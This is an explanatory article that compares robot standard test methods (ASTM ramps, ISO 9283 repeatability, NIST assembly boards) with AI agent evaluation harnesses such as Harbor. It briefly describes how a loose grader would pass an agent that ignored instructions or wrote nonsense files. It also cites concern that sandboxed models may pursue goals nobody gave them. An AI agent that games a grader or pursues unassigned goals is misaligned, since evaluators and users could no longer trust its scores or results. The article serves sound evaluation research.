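# What standardized robot tests can teach evaluators of AI agents about reproducibility

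## What are a standard test method and an agent evaluation environment?

A standard test method is an agreed, published way to measure a capability. Laboratories have long had such methods for properties like the strength of concrete. Since the mid-2000s, engineers have also been writing them for robots. One measures how well a bomb-disposal robot handles a floor of tilted ramps, and another measures how reliably it climbs stairs.

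An agent evaluation environment does a similar job for software. It is an isolated computer system in which an AI agent attempts a task while other software records the attempt and scores it. "Agent" here means an AI model together with the code that lets it act over many steps, for instance by typing commands and reading the output.

People who run either kind of test want results that others can reproduce. A fire service in Australia that reads a robot's score from a laboratory in Maryland needs to know whether the same robot would do as well on ramps built in Perth. A company that reads an agent's score on a public benchmark (a shared set of test tasks) is in much the same position. Robot testers have worked on this problem for two decades. Agent evaluators started later, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices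 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

### The parts of a test method

The clearest definition comes from NIST's work on response robots, machines that a bomb squad or rescue team drives by remote control into places too dangerous for people. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, each standard test method has four parts:

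- **Apparatus:** the physical set-up, which stands in for a task the robot will meet in the field. It gets harder in steps, and it has to be cheap and simple enough for a workshop in another country to build.
- **Procedure:** a script for the robot's operator and, where there is one, the test administrator.
- **Metric:** a number. Usually this is a count of completed repetitions, a repetition being one full pass through the task. Dividing by the elapsed time gives a rate.
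- **Fault condition:** a failure that stops the robot from completing ten or more repetitions in a row, such as a stuck vehicle or a software problem at the operator's control unit. Testers keep a catalogue of these failures, so that recurring ones show up.

NIST's older *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* lists only the first three, although it already has rules for robots that break down during a test.

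Throw Distance, a draft method from that guide, illustrates the list. A buyer wanted reconnaissance robots under 10 kg that people could toss over a wall or onto a roof. NIST built a wall 2.4 metres high, marked circles on the ground behind it and put a barrel in the middle of each circle. The thrower takes two steps and throws the robot. An operator at a remote station, with a restricted view, must then drive the robot around the nearest circle, identify the hazard labels on the barrel and make out random numbers playing inside it. The test repeats this sequence up to 30 times. The metric is the distance thrown, and the driving, looking and listening tasks show whether the robot still works.

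The makers could solve the problem however they liked. Some changed their wheels or sprockets, some changed the materials, and one gave its robot a "flight" behaviour that kept it level and on course in the air. A standard test method allows this freedom. NIST distinguishes it from a "standard robot", which would follow an equipment specification that fixes its size, shape, capabilities and interfaces. Such specifications help different makers' parts work together and reduce costs, but they can also freeze a design too early. A test method measures performance without prescribing a design. Buyers can still write requirements in terms of test results, and NIST reports that military and civilian organisations have used the ground-robot tests to specify purchases worth more than $60 million.

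NIST does not want the tests to surprise anyone, and it encourages operators to practise on the apparatus beforehand. This is sensible when a test measures a skill such as driving a robot over rubble. But if an AI model has seen a test in advance, its score may no longer indicate how well it would do on other tasks.

### Who writes the standards

NIST, a government measurement institute, does most of the design work on the response-robot tests. The US Department of Homeland Security, which began a multi-year partnership with NIST in 2005, provided most of the money. The standards belong to ASTM International, a private standards organisation whose committees vote on drafts. Its subcommittee E54.09 (E54.08.01 in older documents) handles response robots and gives equal representation to robot users, developers and test administrators. This balance helps prevent a maker from shaping the test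 around its own product.

NIST counts more than 50 test methods in the suite for ground, aerial and maritime robots, but not all of them are published standards yet. For ground robots, *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (NIST, 2022) lists 20 published standards, 11 drafts being voted on and 8 prototypes.

A second ASTM committee, F45, covers driverless vehicles, robot arms and grippers, and lately legged robots in factories and warehouses. It was formed in 2014 and is small, with a little over 140 members and 10 standards, according to ASTM International. Several of those standards cover how to document a test (the environmental conditions, the obstacles, the vehicle's configuration) rather than how to score one.

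The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works on a larger scale, through national member bodies. A draft becomes an International Standard if at least 75 percent of the bodies that vote approve it. ISO is relevant here mostly for its statistical methods. Its *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994) includes a basic method for estimating how closely a measurement method's results agree within one laboratory and between laboratories.

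NIST now also writes about AI evaluation. The January 2026 notice accompanied a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models and agents. A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), followed in August and describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design an assessment for its own needs. Both drafts are advice on how to make and run tests, but neither specifies one apparatus and one procedure that a second laboratory could copy, as an ASTM test method does.

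### One software task from start to finish

For agents, the closest equivalent to that apparatus is a folder of files. Harbor's *Tutorial* gives an example from Harbor, an open-source framework by the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The task is to create an SSH key pair, two matching files that let a person log in to a remote computer without typing a password. The instruction specifies the names of the two files and requires that the agent not protect them with a password. The folder contains this instruction, a settings file, a definition of the computing environment, a reference solution and a set of tests.

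The task's author first runs the reference solution, a single command, to prove that the task is solvable. An agent can then attempt it.

1. The harness, the software that runs the whole evaluation, follows the recipe and starts a sandbox. In this case the sandbox is a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a small separate computer. It holds a copy of the Ubuntu operating system and the SSH tools, and little else.
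2. The harness hands the instruction to the scaffold, which is the code around the model. The model produces only text. The scaffold turns that text into keystrokes in the sandbox's terminal, reads the screen and passes the contents back to the model, which then chooses its next step. The loop continues until the agent finishes or its 120 seconds run out.
3. The grader takes over. Here it is a short program that looks at the files in the sandbox. It confirms that both exist, that their access permissions are right and that the public file starts with the correct label.
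4. The grader writes a 1 if every test passes and a 0 otherwise. The harness collects that number, shuts the sandbox down and combines the score with those from other tasks.

Real benchmarks follow the same steps but are much harder. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which runs on Harbor, allows an agent eight hours per task. The terms vary more than the procedure does. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) builds its Inspect framework from a dataset, a solver and a scorer, which correspond roughly to the tasks, the agent and the grader.

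The grader in step 3 checks the files and ignores what the agent has written about them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, explains why with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. However, a grader checks only what its author thought to check. None of the tutorial's tests checks the instruction about the password, so an agent that ignored it would still score 1. So would an agent that put nonsense in the private file and the right label, followed by any word, in the public one. Graders can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

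The sandbox gives every agent the same starting conditions, as a robot's apparatus does. It also keeps the agent contained, which a plywood ramp doesn't need to do for a robot. Containment matters because, as UK AISI points out, testers can't easily predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it.

Scaffolds need more care than the tutorial suggests, because they differ in where they run. Harbor's own scaffold, Terminus-2, runs outside the container and sends keystrokes to it, as Harbor's *Core Concepts* explains. Most other agents, including commercial ones like Claude Code and Codex CLI, run inside the container, so the harness has to install them first. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports that this installation failed on some container images, so the agents never started. Terminus-2 was unaffected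 because it needs only a working command line. Scores on those images would reflect the installation failure rather than the agents' ability to do the tasks.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold under the same conditions, the gap is evidence of how the models compare in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems and can't isolate what either model contributed. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers can't tell from the leaderboard scores alone which one was made. Robot testers avoid this ambiguity by recording the robot's exact configuration at the start, including its batteries and radio, and the guide calls for a full retest if any of it changes.

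### Repeatability and reproducibility

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) call an evaluation pipeline an instrument and count the tools and the environment's starting state as part of an agent's input. If that is right, the usual questions about instruments apply to the pipeline, and measurement science has terms for the two main ones.

If you weigh a bag of flour five times in five minutes on your kitchen scale, the scale's repeatability is how closely the five readings agree. If four neighbours then weigh the same bag, each on their own scale, reproducibility is how closely their readings agree. Reproducibility will usually be worse, since the scales, the worktops and the people all differ. Both are different from accuracy, since a scale that always reads 20 grams too high is still perfectly repeatable.

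The formal definitions, which NIST (1994) took from the international vocabulary of measurement, are similar. Repeatability is the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same thing under the same conditions, meaning the same procedure, observer, instrument and place, within a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement between measurements of the same thing under changed conditions, and a valid statement of it must specify which conditions changed. Below, the changed condition is usually the laboratory.

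For a robot, repeatability means that one laboratory gets similar results when it runs the same machine over the same ramps again, and reproducibility means that a second laboratory also gets them on ramps it built from the published standard. NIST says users can trust data from any participating facility, wherever and whenever the test took place. That is a reasonable design goal, but it was too early to call it a finding when NIST wrote the guide, because all the data up to then came from NIST or from exercises it hosted.

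An agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed, because model outputs vary. Two laboratories should therefore compare the agent's success rates over many repetitions, since a single pass or fail is weak evidence.

The word "reproducible" also has two senses here. Harbor's *Overview* describes its tasks as reproducible pieces of code, which seems to mean that anyone can run the same files again. In measurement, the word describes results. Two laboratories could start from identical files and still report different success rates, which would be a failure of reproducibility only in the measurement sense.

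### A working comparison

The table below pairs the parts of a robot test with their closest software equivalents. The pairings are inferred from the two sets of definitions. Neither NIST nor the builders of agent benchmarks propose them, and evidence about laboratories, operators and cheating may show that some are wrong.

The parallel in the fault row looks weak. When a robot gets stuck, the testers record a failure, but in software it is often unclear whether the agent or the test bench caused an error. *TerminalWorld* reran tasks that had ended in errors after fixing the installation scripts, which is reasonable if the test bench was at fault. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceeded the length limit, and those look more like the agent's own failures.

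The word "trial" can also cause confusion. Anthropic and Harbor use it for a single attempt at a task, which robot testers would call a repetition. Here "trial" has its robot-testing meaning, a set of repetitions scored together.

| Robot test | Nearest software counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Apparatus: terrain, props, instruments | Sandbox and task files | The sandbox must also contain the agent |
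| Procedure: script for operator and administrator | Instruction, time limit and harness settings | Robot operators may practise; for a model, practice can spoil the test |
| Metric: completed repetitions, time taken | Grader's score, combined over tasks and repetitions | The grader may check less than the instruction demands |
| Fault condition | Crash, timeout, refusal or failed installation | The error may belong to the test bench |
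| Robot configuration | Model version, scaffold and their settings | Some evaluations compare models, others whole systems |
| Remote operator | The scaffold, in part | No person steers the agent during the run |
| Test facility and administrator | Harness, and the organisation running it | Much of the administrator's work is automatic |

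## How do response-robot standards specify a test so that others can rebuild it?

A tester who wants to repeat a test developed elsewhere needs a description complete enough to build from. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Continuous Pitch/Roll Ramp* (E2826-20, 2020) is one such description. It is ten pages long and costs $72. The test measures how well a remotely driven robot crosses a floor of tilted ramps, which represents modestly rough ground outdoors or debris in a confined space indoors. The ramps make the robot pitch (tip forwards or backwards) and roll (tip sideways), which tests its grip, its balance and the operator's awareness of its surroundings.

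### One width sets the other dimensions

The builder first chooses the minimum clearance width, W, the narrowest space the robot must get through. The other main dimensions are multiples of W. The lane is 2W wide and at least 6W long. 15° ramps fill the lane, each on a square base with sides of ½W. Two barriers, each W long and less than 5% of W thick, mark out the route.

Builders usually set W to 30, 60, 120 or 240 cm. With W at 120 cm, the lane is 240 cm wide and at least 720 cm long, and the barriers are 120 cm long and less than 6 cm thick. The base of each ramp is 60 cm square, so the shortest permitted lane takes 4 × 12 = 48 ramps. ASTM specifies the proportions and the 15° slope, and builders can calculate the rise from these. The high edge of the sloping board is 60 × tan 15°, or about 16.1 cm, above its low edge. The board has to be longer than the base it covers, at 60 ÷ cos 15°,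 or about 62.1 cm. The table gives the results for all four sizes.

| W | Lane width | Minimum lane length | Ramp base | Rise of each ramp | Barrier length | Barrier thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 60 cm | 180 cm | 15 cm square | 4.0 cm | 30 cm | under 1.5 cm |
| 60 cm | 120 cm | 360 cm | 30 cm square | 8.0 cm | 60 cm | under 3 cm |
| 120 cm | 240 cm | 720 cm | 60 cm square | 16.1 cm | 120 cm | under 6 cm |
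| 240 cm | 480 cm | 1,440 cm | 120 cm square | 32.2 cm | 240 cm | under 12 cm |

The ramps form peaks and valleys with no steps between them, so ASTM calls the terrain continuous. Because the bases are square, a builder can rotate the ramps in place to make harder ground, such as the broken surface in ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Crossing Pitch/Roll Ramp* (2020). The half-width base puts a seam between ramps down the middle of the narrow parts of the route at every size, so a small robot in a small lane meets the same pattern as a large robot in a large one.

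The clearance W should match the place where the robot will work. NIST explains in its guide that a robot that must board an airliner and turn round inside should take the test in a narrow lane, whatever its size. The 240 cm clearance represents roadsides and car parks.

ASTM sets no upper limit on the lane's length, because large robots may need more room to get around the barriers. A longer lane could lengthen the drive in each repetition, so a second laboratory would need to know the length as well as W.

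### Materials that any builder can buy

The ramp surface is oriented strand board (OSB, a building panel made of pressed wood flakes), plywood or a similar material. ASTM aims for a fairly consistent surface with low friction, and NIST compares OSB to dusty concrete. Because the standard names a material instead of a friction value, testers need no special instrument to check the surface. But boards from two suppliers may not be equally slippery, and "similar material" allows still more variation.

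Lumber posts hold the ramps up, and a wooden border stops them from sliding apart. Walls are optional and make the test harder. A 120 cm apparatus, built slightly undersized, fits inside a shipping container, so a fire service can set up a test facility in its car park.

ASTM gives every dimension in metric and US units, which are deliberately not exact conversions of each other. It pairs 120 cm with 4 feet, which is 121.9 cm, so an American lane is about 1.6% larger than a European one. Exact conversions would force some builders to cut or order odd sizes. ASTM considers the difference too small to affect results and treats each set of units as a separate standard. This engineering judgement is plausible for a robot driving over wooden ramps.

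Giving each dimension in both metric and US units also helps a careful builder catch misprints, because the two numbers won't agree, though this probably wasn't the intention. E2826-20 gives the inside width of a shipping container as less than "2400 cm [8 ft]". ASTM's *Standard Terminology for Evaluating Response Robot Capabilities* (2023) gives a clearance of 120 cm as 96 inches in one example, twice the right figure.

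Some designs turn out to be too hard to build. Jacoff (2022), in *Ground Tests*, gives two examples from his work as NIST's test director. An elevated version of the crossing ramps was difficult to make and didn't provide the intended challenge. Stepfields, arrays of wooden posts of different heights, date from 2003 and remain a standard test, but they are the most expensive apparatus NIST builds. Jacoff wants something easier to rearrange, especially for legged robots, and has prototypes made from pallets and crates. These are cheap but less versatile, since the pallets hardly challenge remotely driven robots and the crates don't suit robots with tracks.

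### Which results can be compared

The robot can follow either of two paths around the barriers. On the figure-8 path it only drives forwards, alternating left and right turns, which fits a long journey into a small space. On the zig-zag path it drives forwards to the far end and then reverses back, as it might have to in a passage too narrow to turn around in. Jacoff dates the figure-8 path to 2012 and the zig-zag path to 2019.

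ASTM rules out comparing results between the two paths, because they measure different capabilities, and between sizes, because the clearances and distances differ. With four usual sizes and two paths, one standard number therefore covers eight separate tests. Related standards also limit comparisons. In ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Variable Diagonal Rail* (2021), robots climb over timbers laid at 45°, and results from an open approach are not comparable with results from a walled one.

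Under these rules, eight small groups of robots allow fewer comparisons than one large group would. But the rules keep readers from ranking two robots that took different tests. Agent benchmarks could list forbidden comparisons in the same way, such as ranking models that ran in different scaffolds. This suggestion is an inference from the robot standards, which don't discuss AI agents.

Lighting is another condition to record. E2826-20 defines lighted as more than 150 lux and dark as less than 0.1 lux. For comparison, the diagonal-rail standard lists indoor public spaces at roughly 100 to 500 lux and a clear moonlit night at about 0.01 lux. Testers who use both conditions need a light meter.

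The thresholds vary between documents, however. NIST's older guide defines lighted as more than 300 lux, while a sample form in the same guide uses 100. A room at 200 lux is therefore lighted under E2826-20 and the form, but not under the guide's own definition. This may matter little for a robot crossing ramps but could matter more in vision tests. A laboratory that copies the wrong document will build a slightly different test without knowing it.

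### What happens in a trial

During a test, the operator sits out of sight and earshot of the robot and relies on its cameras and other sensors. Operators are allowed to watch the robot directly while practising. If they could watch from beside the lane during the test, a good view might make up for a bad camera, and the result would be a poorer measure of the whole system. To compare robots, NIST uses expert operators whom the manufacturers choose.

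A repetition counts once the robot has roughly followed the path and crossed the centreline of the lane without a fault. ASTM lists three potential faults:

- The robot touches the apparatus in a way that makes someone adjust or repair it.
- Anyone helps the robot or its operator, whether by sight, sound or touch.
- The robot leaves the apparatus during the trial.

Testers aren't allowed to catch a falling robot by hand. They use a belay, or safety rope, and tightening it to save the robot is also a fault. ASTM's terminology standard defines a fault more broadly, as any situation in which the robot can't continue without human intervention or has broken a defined rule.

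A trial has 10 to 30 repetitions, a number that NIST links to a target of 80% reliability, and should take 10 to 30 minutes. ASTM ranks completeness (how much of the task the robot finished) as the most important metric, followed by reliability (how dependably it did so) and efficiency (how fast it was). NIST deliberately puts less emphasis on speed so that the tests don't all become races.

In a sample form in NIST's guide, a fictional robot attempts a staircase 30 times. It loses a track on the 7th attempt, flips over on the 13th and drops its camera on the 28th. It completes the other 27 repetitions in a stated 15 minutes, or 1.8 per minute. The form records the time and cause of each failure, so an engineer can see that three different things went wrong.

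On the 22nd repetition the administrator also stopped the trial to replace the belay rope. The form marks this as an administrative pause, which doesn't count against the robot or toward the elapsed time. Evaluators of AI agents could use a similar category for failures of the test bench, such as the installation errors in *TerminalWorld*, once they establish that the agent wasn't at fault.

### When a robot gets stuck or its maker opts out

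A single breakdown doesn't have to end the test. NIST's guide lets the operator call a "Field Maintenance Reset", leave the control station and return the robot to the start. The operator and any helpers then have up to 10 minutes to repair it, unless the sponsor sets another limit, and it must stay at the start point. They can use only the tools photographed with the robot beforehand, and no spare parts apart from items like tape and cable ties. NIST designed these restrictions to resemble a repair in the field, where a bomb squad has only what it brought.

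NIST allows up to three such interventions in a trial of 30 repetitions, and testers fill in a separate form for each. After a week, the forms also show which tools a buyer will need to carry.

The guide contradicts itself on one point, though. The text describes the reset as a way to continue to the end of the trial, but a note on the repair form reproduced in the guide says that a trial ends whenever the operator leaves the station to inspect or fix the robot. Two laboratories could follow the guide and score the same breakdown differently. Written procedures for AI evaluations will probably contain similar conflicts, and a second laboratory is well placed to find them because it has to work from the text alone.

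Manufacturers can also abstain, which in ASTM's terminology standard means that the manufacturer or its operator either declines to take a test or takes it and declines to release the result. The administrator then stamps the results page "ABSTAINED", which shows readers that the test was available and that the manufacturer accepts that the result is missing.

NIST allows abstentions because developers will try hard tests, and learn from them, if a bad result has no public consequences. However, this means readers can't distinguish a robot that has no arm from one whose arm performed badly. NIST therefore tells buyers to treat an abstention on a mission-critical test as a failure until the robot demonstrates otherwise.

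AI companies likewise choose which benchmark results to publish. A rule modelled on the robot tests would let them withhold a score but require them to disclose that they had done so. It would work only if someone agreed beforehand on which tests apply, as the sponsor of a robot evaluation does.

### Naming and freezing the robot

An exact copy of the apparatus is of little use if the second laboratory tests a different robot, so the procedure in E2826-20 begins with the robot. Testers give each configuration a unique name and keep its volume, weight, centre of gravity and major parts, such as the tracks, arm, radio and control unit, the same for all relevant tests. If the configuration changes during a trial, the trial is invalid. A maker can enter several configurations of one robot, but each needs its own results.

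For the details, NIST's guide refers testers to the 2007 edition of practice E2592. ASTM has since split the subject between two standards. *Standard Practice for Evaluating Response Robots* (2024), the current E2592, covers packaging and setup time. *Standard Practice for Evaluating Response Robot Logistics* (2017), numbered E3132, now covers configuration, and ASTM reapproved it in November 2025.

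E3132 has testers document the robot's hardware in detail. They photograph the robot in front of walls marked with a 20 cm grid, preferably with a long lens to reduce distortion. They weigh the robot, its battery and its control unit, measure how far its arm reaches in each direction, and note each camera's field of view and the radio's power and frequency. They also time the setup, from packed cases on the ground to a working robot, and leave the timer running if something goes wrong. They choose every manual setting before the tests begin, and any later adjustment counts as a new configuration.

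ASTM is much less strict about software. After listing the hardware that must stay fixed, E2826-20 notes that subtler changes to the system or its software are harder to track and "may typically be disregarded". Oddly, under the two standards together, updating the robot's software may not make a new configuration, even though adjusting a knob on a camera does.

This is a reasonable shortcut for a robot that a person drives by remote control, since tracks and weight probably decide most of what happens on a ramp. It is harder to defend for robots that partly drive themselves, because a software change to an automatic feature could affect how often the robot falls over. ASTM encourages such features in the same document.

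For AI agents, the exemption would cover nearly everything, because the model, its instructions and the scaffold are all software. A small change to any of them can alter the result, so evaluators could adopt the rule that a changed configuration needs a new name, but they would have to drop the exemption. ASTM's reason for the exemption is also weaker when evaluators hold the files themselves, since a computer can check whether two copies are identical.

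NIST has a check that takes less work and may transfer better to AI agents. When a robot is brought back to demonstrate an improvement, it repeats a sample of tests from across the suite to confirm it still matches the earlier configuration. NIST's example has six tests, including endurance, radio communications and the crossing ramps. After a minor update to an agent, evaluators could similarly rerun a few tasks of each kind before combining new results with old ones.

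### Many small tests and no total score

ASTM breaks a mission such as bomb disposal into elemental tasks, like crossing ramps, and writes a test for each, so that users can assemble the combination they need. A full evaluation usually has 20 to 30 tests, of which the buyer may consider 5 to 10 essential. Most tests take less than an hour, and a reliable robot can finish the set within a week.

The choice of tests depends on the mission. The Pentagon's organisation for countering improvised explosives picked 27 tests when it bought throwable reconnaissance robots. A group of bomb squads around Washington picked 29 for robots that would handle suspicious packages on buses and trains.

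The tests for robot arms use the same kind of cheap, repeatable apparatus as the ramps. *Ground Tests* (Jacoff, 2022), a companion to Jacoff's slides on mobility, describes a 120 cm length of lumber with five targets at different heights and angles. A second apparatus has five targets arranged around a point, which requires more dexterity. Each target has an 8 mm hole, and Jacoff recommends lining it with a threaded metal insert called a T-nut, which protects the wood and keeps the gap around the tool the same after many attempts. The slides link to an online shop for the parts.

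In one task, the robot has to push a thin tool into each of five holes. It earns one point for touching a hole with the tip and four more for inserting the tool 25 mm, for a maximum of 25 points. The robot on Jacoff's sample form scores 5, 5, 5, 1 and 0, a total of 16. The single point shows that the arm could reach the fourth hole but not line up the tool. An all-or-nothing grader like the one in Harbor's tutorial would record only a failure.

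ASTM's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* lists 24 active standards and 26 proposed new ones. The test for inspection with a robot arm is now a standard, but the tool task is still a proposal. Some newer tests reuse existing apparatus. For example, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Endurance Using Reproducible Terrains* (2023) can use the continuous ramps to measure how long a robot keeps going.

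NIST collected the results in a database called the Response Robot Capabilities Compendium. Bar charts compare all the robots of a class on each test, rather than reducing each robot to a single number. One chart shows the speeds of eight small robots over surfaces including sand, gravel, both kinds of ramp and stepfields. A missing bar means the robot abstained. The sponsor of the tests receives a chart that names every robot, while each developer receives one that names only its own.

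Buyers can also filter the database by setting a minimum result for each test that matters to them and seeing how many robots remain. If a demanding threshold has removed nearly all of them, relaxing it slightly may bring several back. This helps because adding one capability can weaken another. An arm lets a robot pick things up, but its weight may stop the robot from climbing stairs. An average over all the tests would hide that trade-off and apply the same priorities to buyers with different missions.

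According to NIST, a robot that can't complete the relevant tests probably can't do the job. Completing them makes success much more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Conditions in the field are more complicated than in the tests, so NIST also embeds the apparatus in realistic scenarios.

AI evaluators who report one average per benchmark could easily adopt the side-by-side charts. Elemental tests would be harder to copy. Many agent tasks resemble whole missions, and a failure after several hours of work may not show which skill the agent lacked. Engineers can write separate tests for a staircase and a doorway, but it is less obvious how to divide a long programming task into parts, or whether an agent that passed a test of each part could complete the whole task.

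Each result in the Compendium typically goes through five reviews. The administrator and the operator check the form together right after the trial, and both initial it. The test team then checks twice that the handwritten data were copied correctly into the electronic form, and discusses anything unusual. Next, the developer reviews the result and can raise objections. Last, the test director reviews it alongside a video with four synchronised views, which include the robot, the operator's screen and the operator's actions. The developer's review should catch errors that nobody else would notice, but this review and the right to abstain also give manufacturers considerable influence over what buyers see.

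## How are manufacturing robots tested?

Testers can hold nearly everything constant for a robot arm in a factory, but much less for a driverless cart in a warehouse. The arm may repeat one movement all day, bolted to the floor of a heated hall, while the cart has to work among people, pallets and patches of sunlight.

Conditions such as the temperature or the position of a part could affect a test's result. A tester can fix each condition at one value, vary it at random, or leave it alone and record it. ISO's test for robot arms fixes almost every condition. NIST's assembly tests randomize where the parts are, and ASTM's practices for factory vehicles rely heavily on written records.

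### Sending an arm back to the same point

ISO's *Robots manipulateurs industriels* (1998), which engineers usually call ISO 9283, describes tests for 14 groups of characteristics of industrial robot arms, from overshoot to how far the arm deflects under a load. The 1998 edition is still current, although BSI's identical British edition, *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998), is under review.

The most widely quoted characteristic is pose repeatability, which is how closely the poses an arm reaches agree when it returns many times to one commanded pose from the same direction. A pose is a position and an orientation. Robotics professor Ilian Bonev writes in Robohub's *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots* (2014) that position repeatability is the only positioning figure in manufacturers' brochures. It is usually between 0.010 and 0.100 mm.

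Engineers begin with an imaginary cube, the largest that fits in the part of the workspace where they expect to use the arm most. They choose five points on one of the cube's diagonal planes, one at the centre and four near the corners. The arm visits the five points in turn 30 times, carrying its full rated load at full speed. The room must stay within 2 °C of the chosen temperature, normally 20 °C. ISO also has engineers shield the robot and the instruments from draughts and sunlight, and prefers that both stand in the room overnight before the test.

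For each point, the engineers average the attained positions to find their centre. They then measure the straight-line distance from each attained position to that centre, and calculate:

position repeatability = mean distance + 3 × standard deviation of the distances

Suppose an arm makes just four visits to a point, all at the right height.

| Visit | Right of the target | Beyond the target | Distance from the centre |
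|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 mm | 0 mm | 0.010 mm |
| 2 | 0.090 mm | 0 mm | 0.010 mm |
| 3 | 0.100 mm | 0.020 mm | 0.020 mm |
| 4 | 0.100 mm | −0.020 mm | 0.020 mm |

The centre of these positions is 0.100 mm to the right of the target. The positions' distances from this centre average 0.015 mm, with a standard deviation of about 0.0058 mm (dividing by one less than the number of visits). The repeatability is therefore 0.015 + 3 × 0.0058, or about 0.032 mm. The 0.100 mm miss doesn't affect this figure because ISO treats it separately as accuracy.

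The formula can give a robot a better repeatability figure even when its visits end further from the centre. If all four visits had ended 0.020 mm from the centre, the standard deviation would be zero and the repeatability 0.020 mm. That figure is better than the first arm's, even though two of the visits ended further from the centre than the first arm's did and none ended closer. Real data from 30 visits are unlikely to be so neat, but a single number still can't describe the pattern of the errors.

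ISO limits measurement uncertainty to 25% of the measured quantity, which is only 0.0025 mm for a repeatability of 0.010 mm. Robohub reports that Bonev believes manufacturers use laser trackers but doubts that the trackers are accurate enough. He built a probe from three digital indicators for less than $6,000 and used it to test two arms, each with the tool in five orientations. The FANUC arm's repeatability averaged 0.020 mm, which matched its specification. The ABB arm's averaged 0.013 mm, worse than the specified 0.010 mm.

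In some orientations, however, the FANUC arm's figure rose to 0.040 mm, twice the specification. Bonev didn't use ISO's test positions, so this doesn't prove the brochure wrong. But a figure that is correct for the standard test could mislead a buyer whose job requires one of those orientations.

Evaluators of AI agents could borrow the 25% rule by treating the grader as the measuring instrument. A grader that misjudges 2 attempts in 100 would be accurate enough to test an agent that fails 40% of the time, but not one that fails 4% of the time. ISO wrote the rule for instruments that measure robots, so applying it to graders is an inference.

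ISO also has a test for replacing one robot with another, which Hexagon, a maker of measuring instruments, describes in its *ISO 9283 Summary*. Engineers set the commanded poses with one robot, run the same commands on five robots and find the greatest distance between the centres reached by any two of them. A factory needs this figure if it wants to replace a broken arm without reprogramming the new one. Developers face a similar question when they put a new model into a scaffold built for an old one.

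### The same test on a humanoid

In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) tried an adapted version of the ISO test on the UR10e, an arm from Universal Robots, and the G1, a humanoid from Unitree. They ran the complete procedure three times on each robot. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 mm in every trial, with results that agreed to the fifth decimal place. The humanoid's average displacement and the spread of its results both varied substantially from trial to trial.

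ISO's pose repeatability is a property of the robot, while Weng and colleagues are interested in the repeatability of the test. A test of an imprecise robot can still be repeatable. If the G1 had shown the same large average displacement in all three trials, testers could have concluded that it was imprecise and said by how much. But the average changed between trials, so a buyer who saw only one trial could have formed the wrong impression.

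Weng and colleagues accept that the G1's limitations may explain part of the variation, and they don't separate the possible causes. One plausible reason is that ISO's controls suit an arm on a rigid mount. Temperature, load and speed probably account for much of what could change the arm's movements, so fixing them leaves little variation. A humanoid also has to keep its balance, and controlling the temperature doesn't help with that. Testers who move a method to a less predictable machine therefore need to check again that it gives stable results, even if they copy every step.

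The usual repeatability calculations also assume that each visit is an independent sample from an error distribution that stays the same, which may not be true. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that real robots often drift as they repeat a movement. ISO's procedures partly address drift. Engineers warm up the robot if its manufacturer says so, collect the data as quickly as possible, and measure drift in a separate test that starts with the robot cold and can last eight hours. It is unclear whether these precautions would be enough for a humanoid.

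Another of their examples is closer to AI agents because it tests driving software. The testing program, NADE, surrounds an automated car with traffic that behaves more dangerously than usual, so that rare crashes turn up sooner, and corrects for the extra danger when it estimates the risk. A run stops once the margin of error has shrunk to a set fraction of the estimate. Weng and colleagues ran the original open-source code in pairs against the same driving system. The results within a pair often differed widely, so sharing identical files made the test easy to rerun but did not make its results repeatable.

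Their remedy applies to any test that estimates an average, such as an agent's success rate, from samples whose scores have an upper and a lower limit. It divides the range of possible results into cells, so that slightly different estimates usually lead to the same reported result. With cells five percentage points wide, for example, estimates of 71% and 74% would both be reported as "70 to 75%". Laboratories could follow different procedures as long as each one's estimate was accurate enough. The reported result is less precise, however, and two estimates on either side of a boundary, such as 74.9% and 75.1%, would still fall into different cells.

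### Boards of pegs, gears and cables

An assembly robot has to find a part, pick it up and fit it to something else, so its performance depends on much more than its ability to return to a point. NIST designed four assembly task boards to test these skills. The table combines descriptions from NIST's *Assembly Performance Metrics and Test Methods* and Kimble's *Benchmarking Protocols for Evaluating Small Parts Robotic Assembly Systems* slides.

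| Board | Parts | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight pegs and four nuts in sizes from 4 to 16 mm, three gears, four electrical connectors | Insert pegs, thread nuts, mesh gears, plug in connectors |
| 2 | Six collars, six pulleys and sprockets, six bolts with washers, two belts, a chain, three tensioners | Align and insert parts, thread bolts, fit belts and tighten them |
| 3 | Three cables of different thickness and stiffness, with pegs, plastic tubes and sockets | Route each cable round the pegs, weave it through the tubes and plug it in |
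| 4 | Wires, pins and connectors | Build a wire harness from a diagram and remove it from the board |

The parts are ordinary products that laboratories in many countries can buy cheaply. NIST also publishes drawings for cutting the boards and printing the plastic pieces, and the University of Massachusetts Lowell sells a finished version of Board 1.

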